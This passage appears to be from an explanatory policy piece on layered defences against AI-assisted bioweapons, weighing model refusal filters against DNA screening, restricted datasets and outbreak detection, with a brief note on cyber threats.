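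For this reason RAND (2026) proposed using nine measures together against attacks at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19. Steph Guerra, the lead author, argues that an attacker could get round any one of them. The measures are meant to limit access to information and materials, detect signs of misuse, and deter attackers, partly through a public-health system that could contain an outbreak.

Suppose a model's filter stops 60% of attackers and DNA screening stops 70% of the rest, so that 12% get past both. If the developer loosens the filter to stop only 40%, then 18% get through. Raising the screening rate to 80% brings the figure back to 12%, and the looser filter blocks far fewer biologists. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the two defences fail independently, when an attacker skilled enough to fool one is more likely to fool the other. Developers would still need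 strict filters on requests for help with evading DNA screening, but few honest users ask for that.

Outside protection can also shift the burden to other scientists. RAND's plan would restrict some open biological datasets and design tools, and Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) points out that this could slow research. Guerra wants tiered access so that legitimate scientists can still use the most sensitive data. Academics who now download it freely would have to prove who they are, and would face the same risk of exclusion as in the AI companies' own programmes.

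DNA screening does nothing about chemical weapons, toxins extracted from plants, or microbes collected from nature. A state weapons programme can make its own DNA, and American rules have less force over suppliers abroad. For some of these threats, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment, and improving outbreak detection.

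Cyberattacks have no equivalent checkpoint, since an attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection. The closest outside protection is fixing flaws before anyone exploits them, and a filter that blocks defenders hinders that work.
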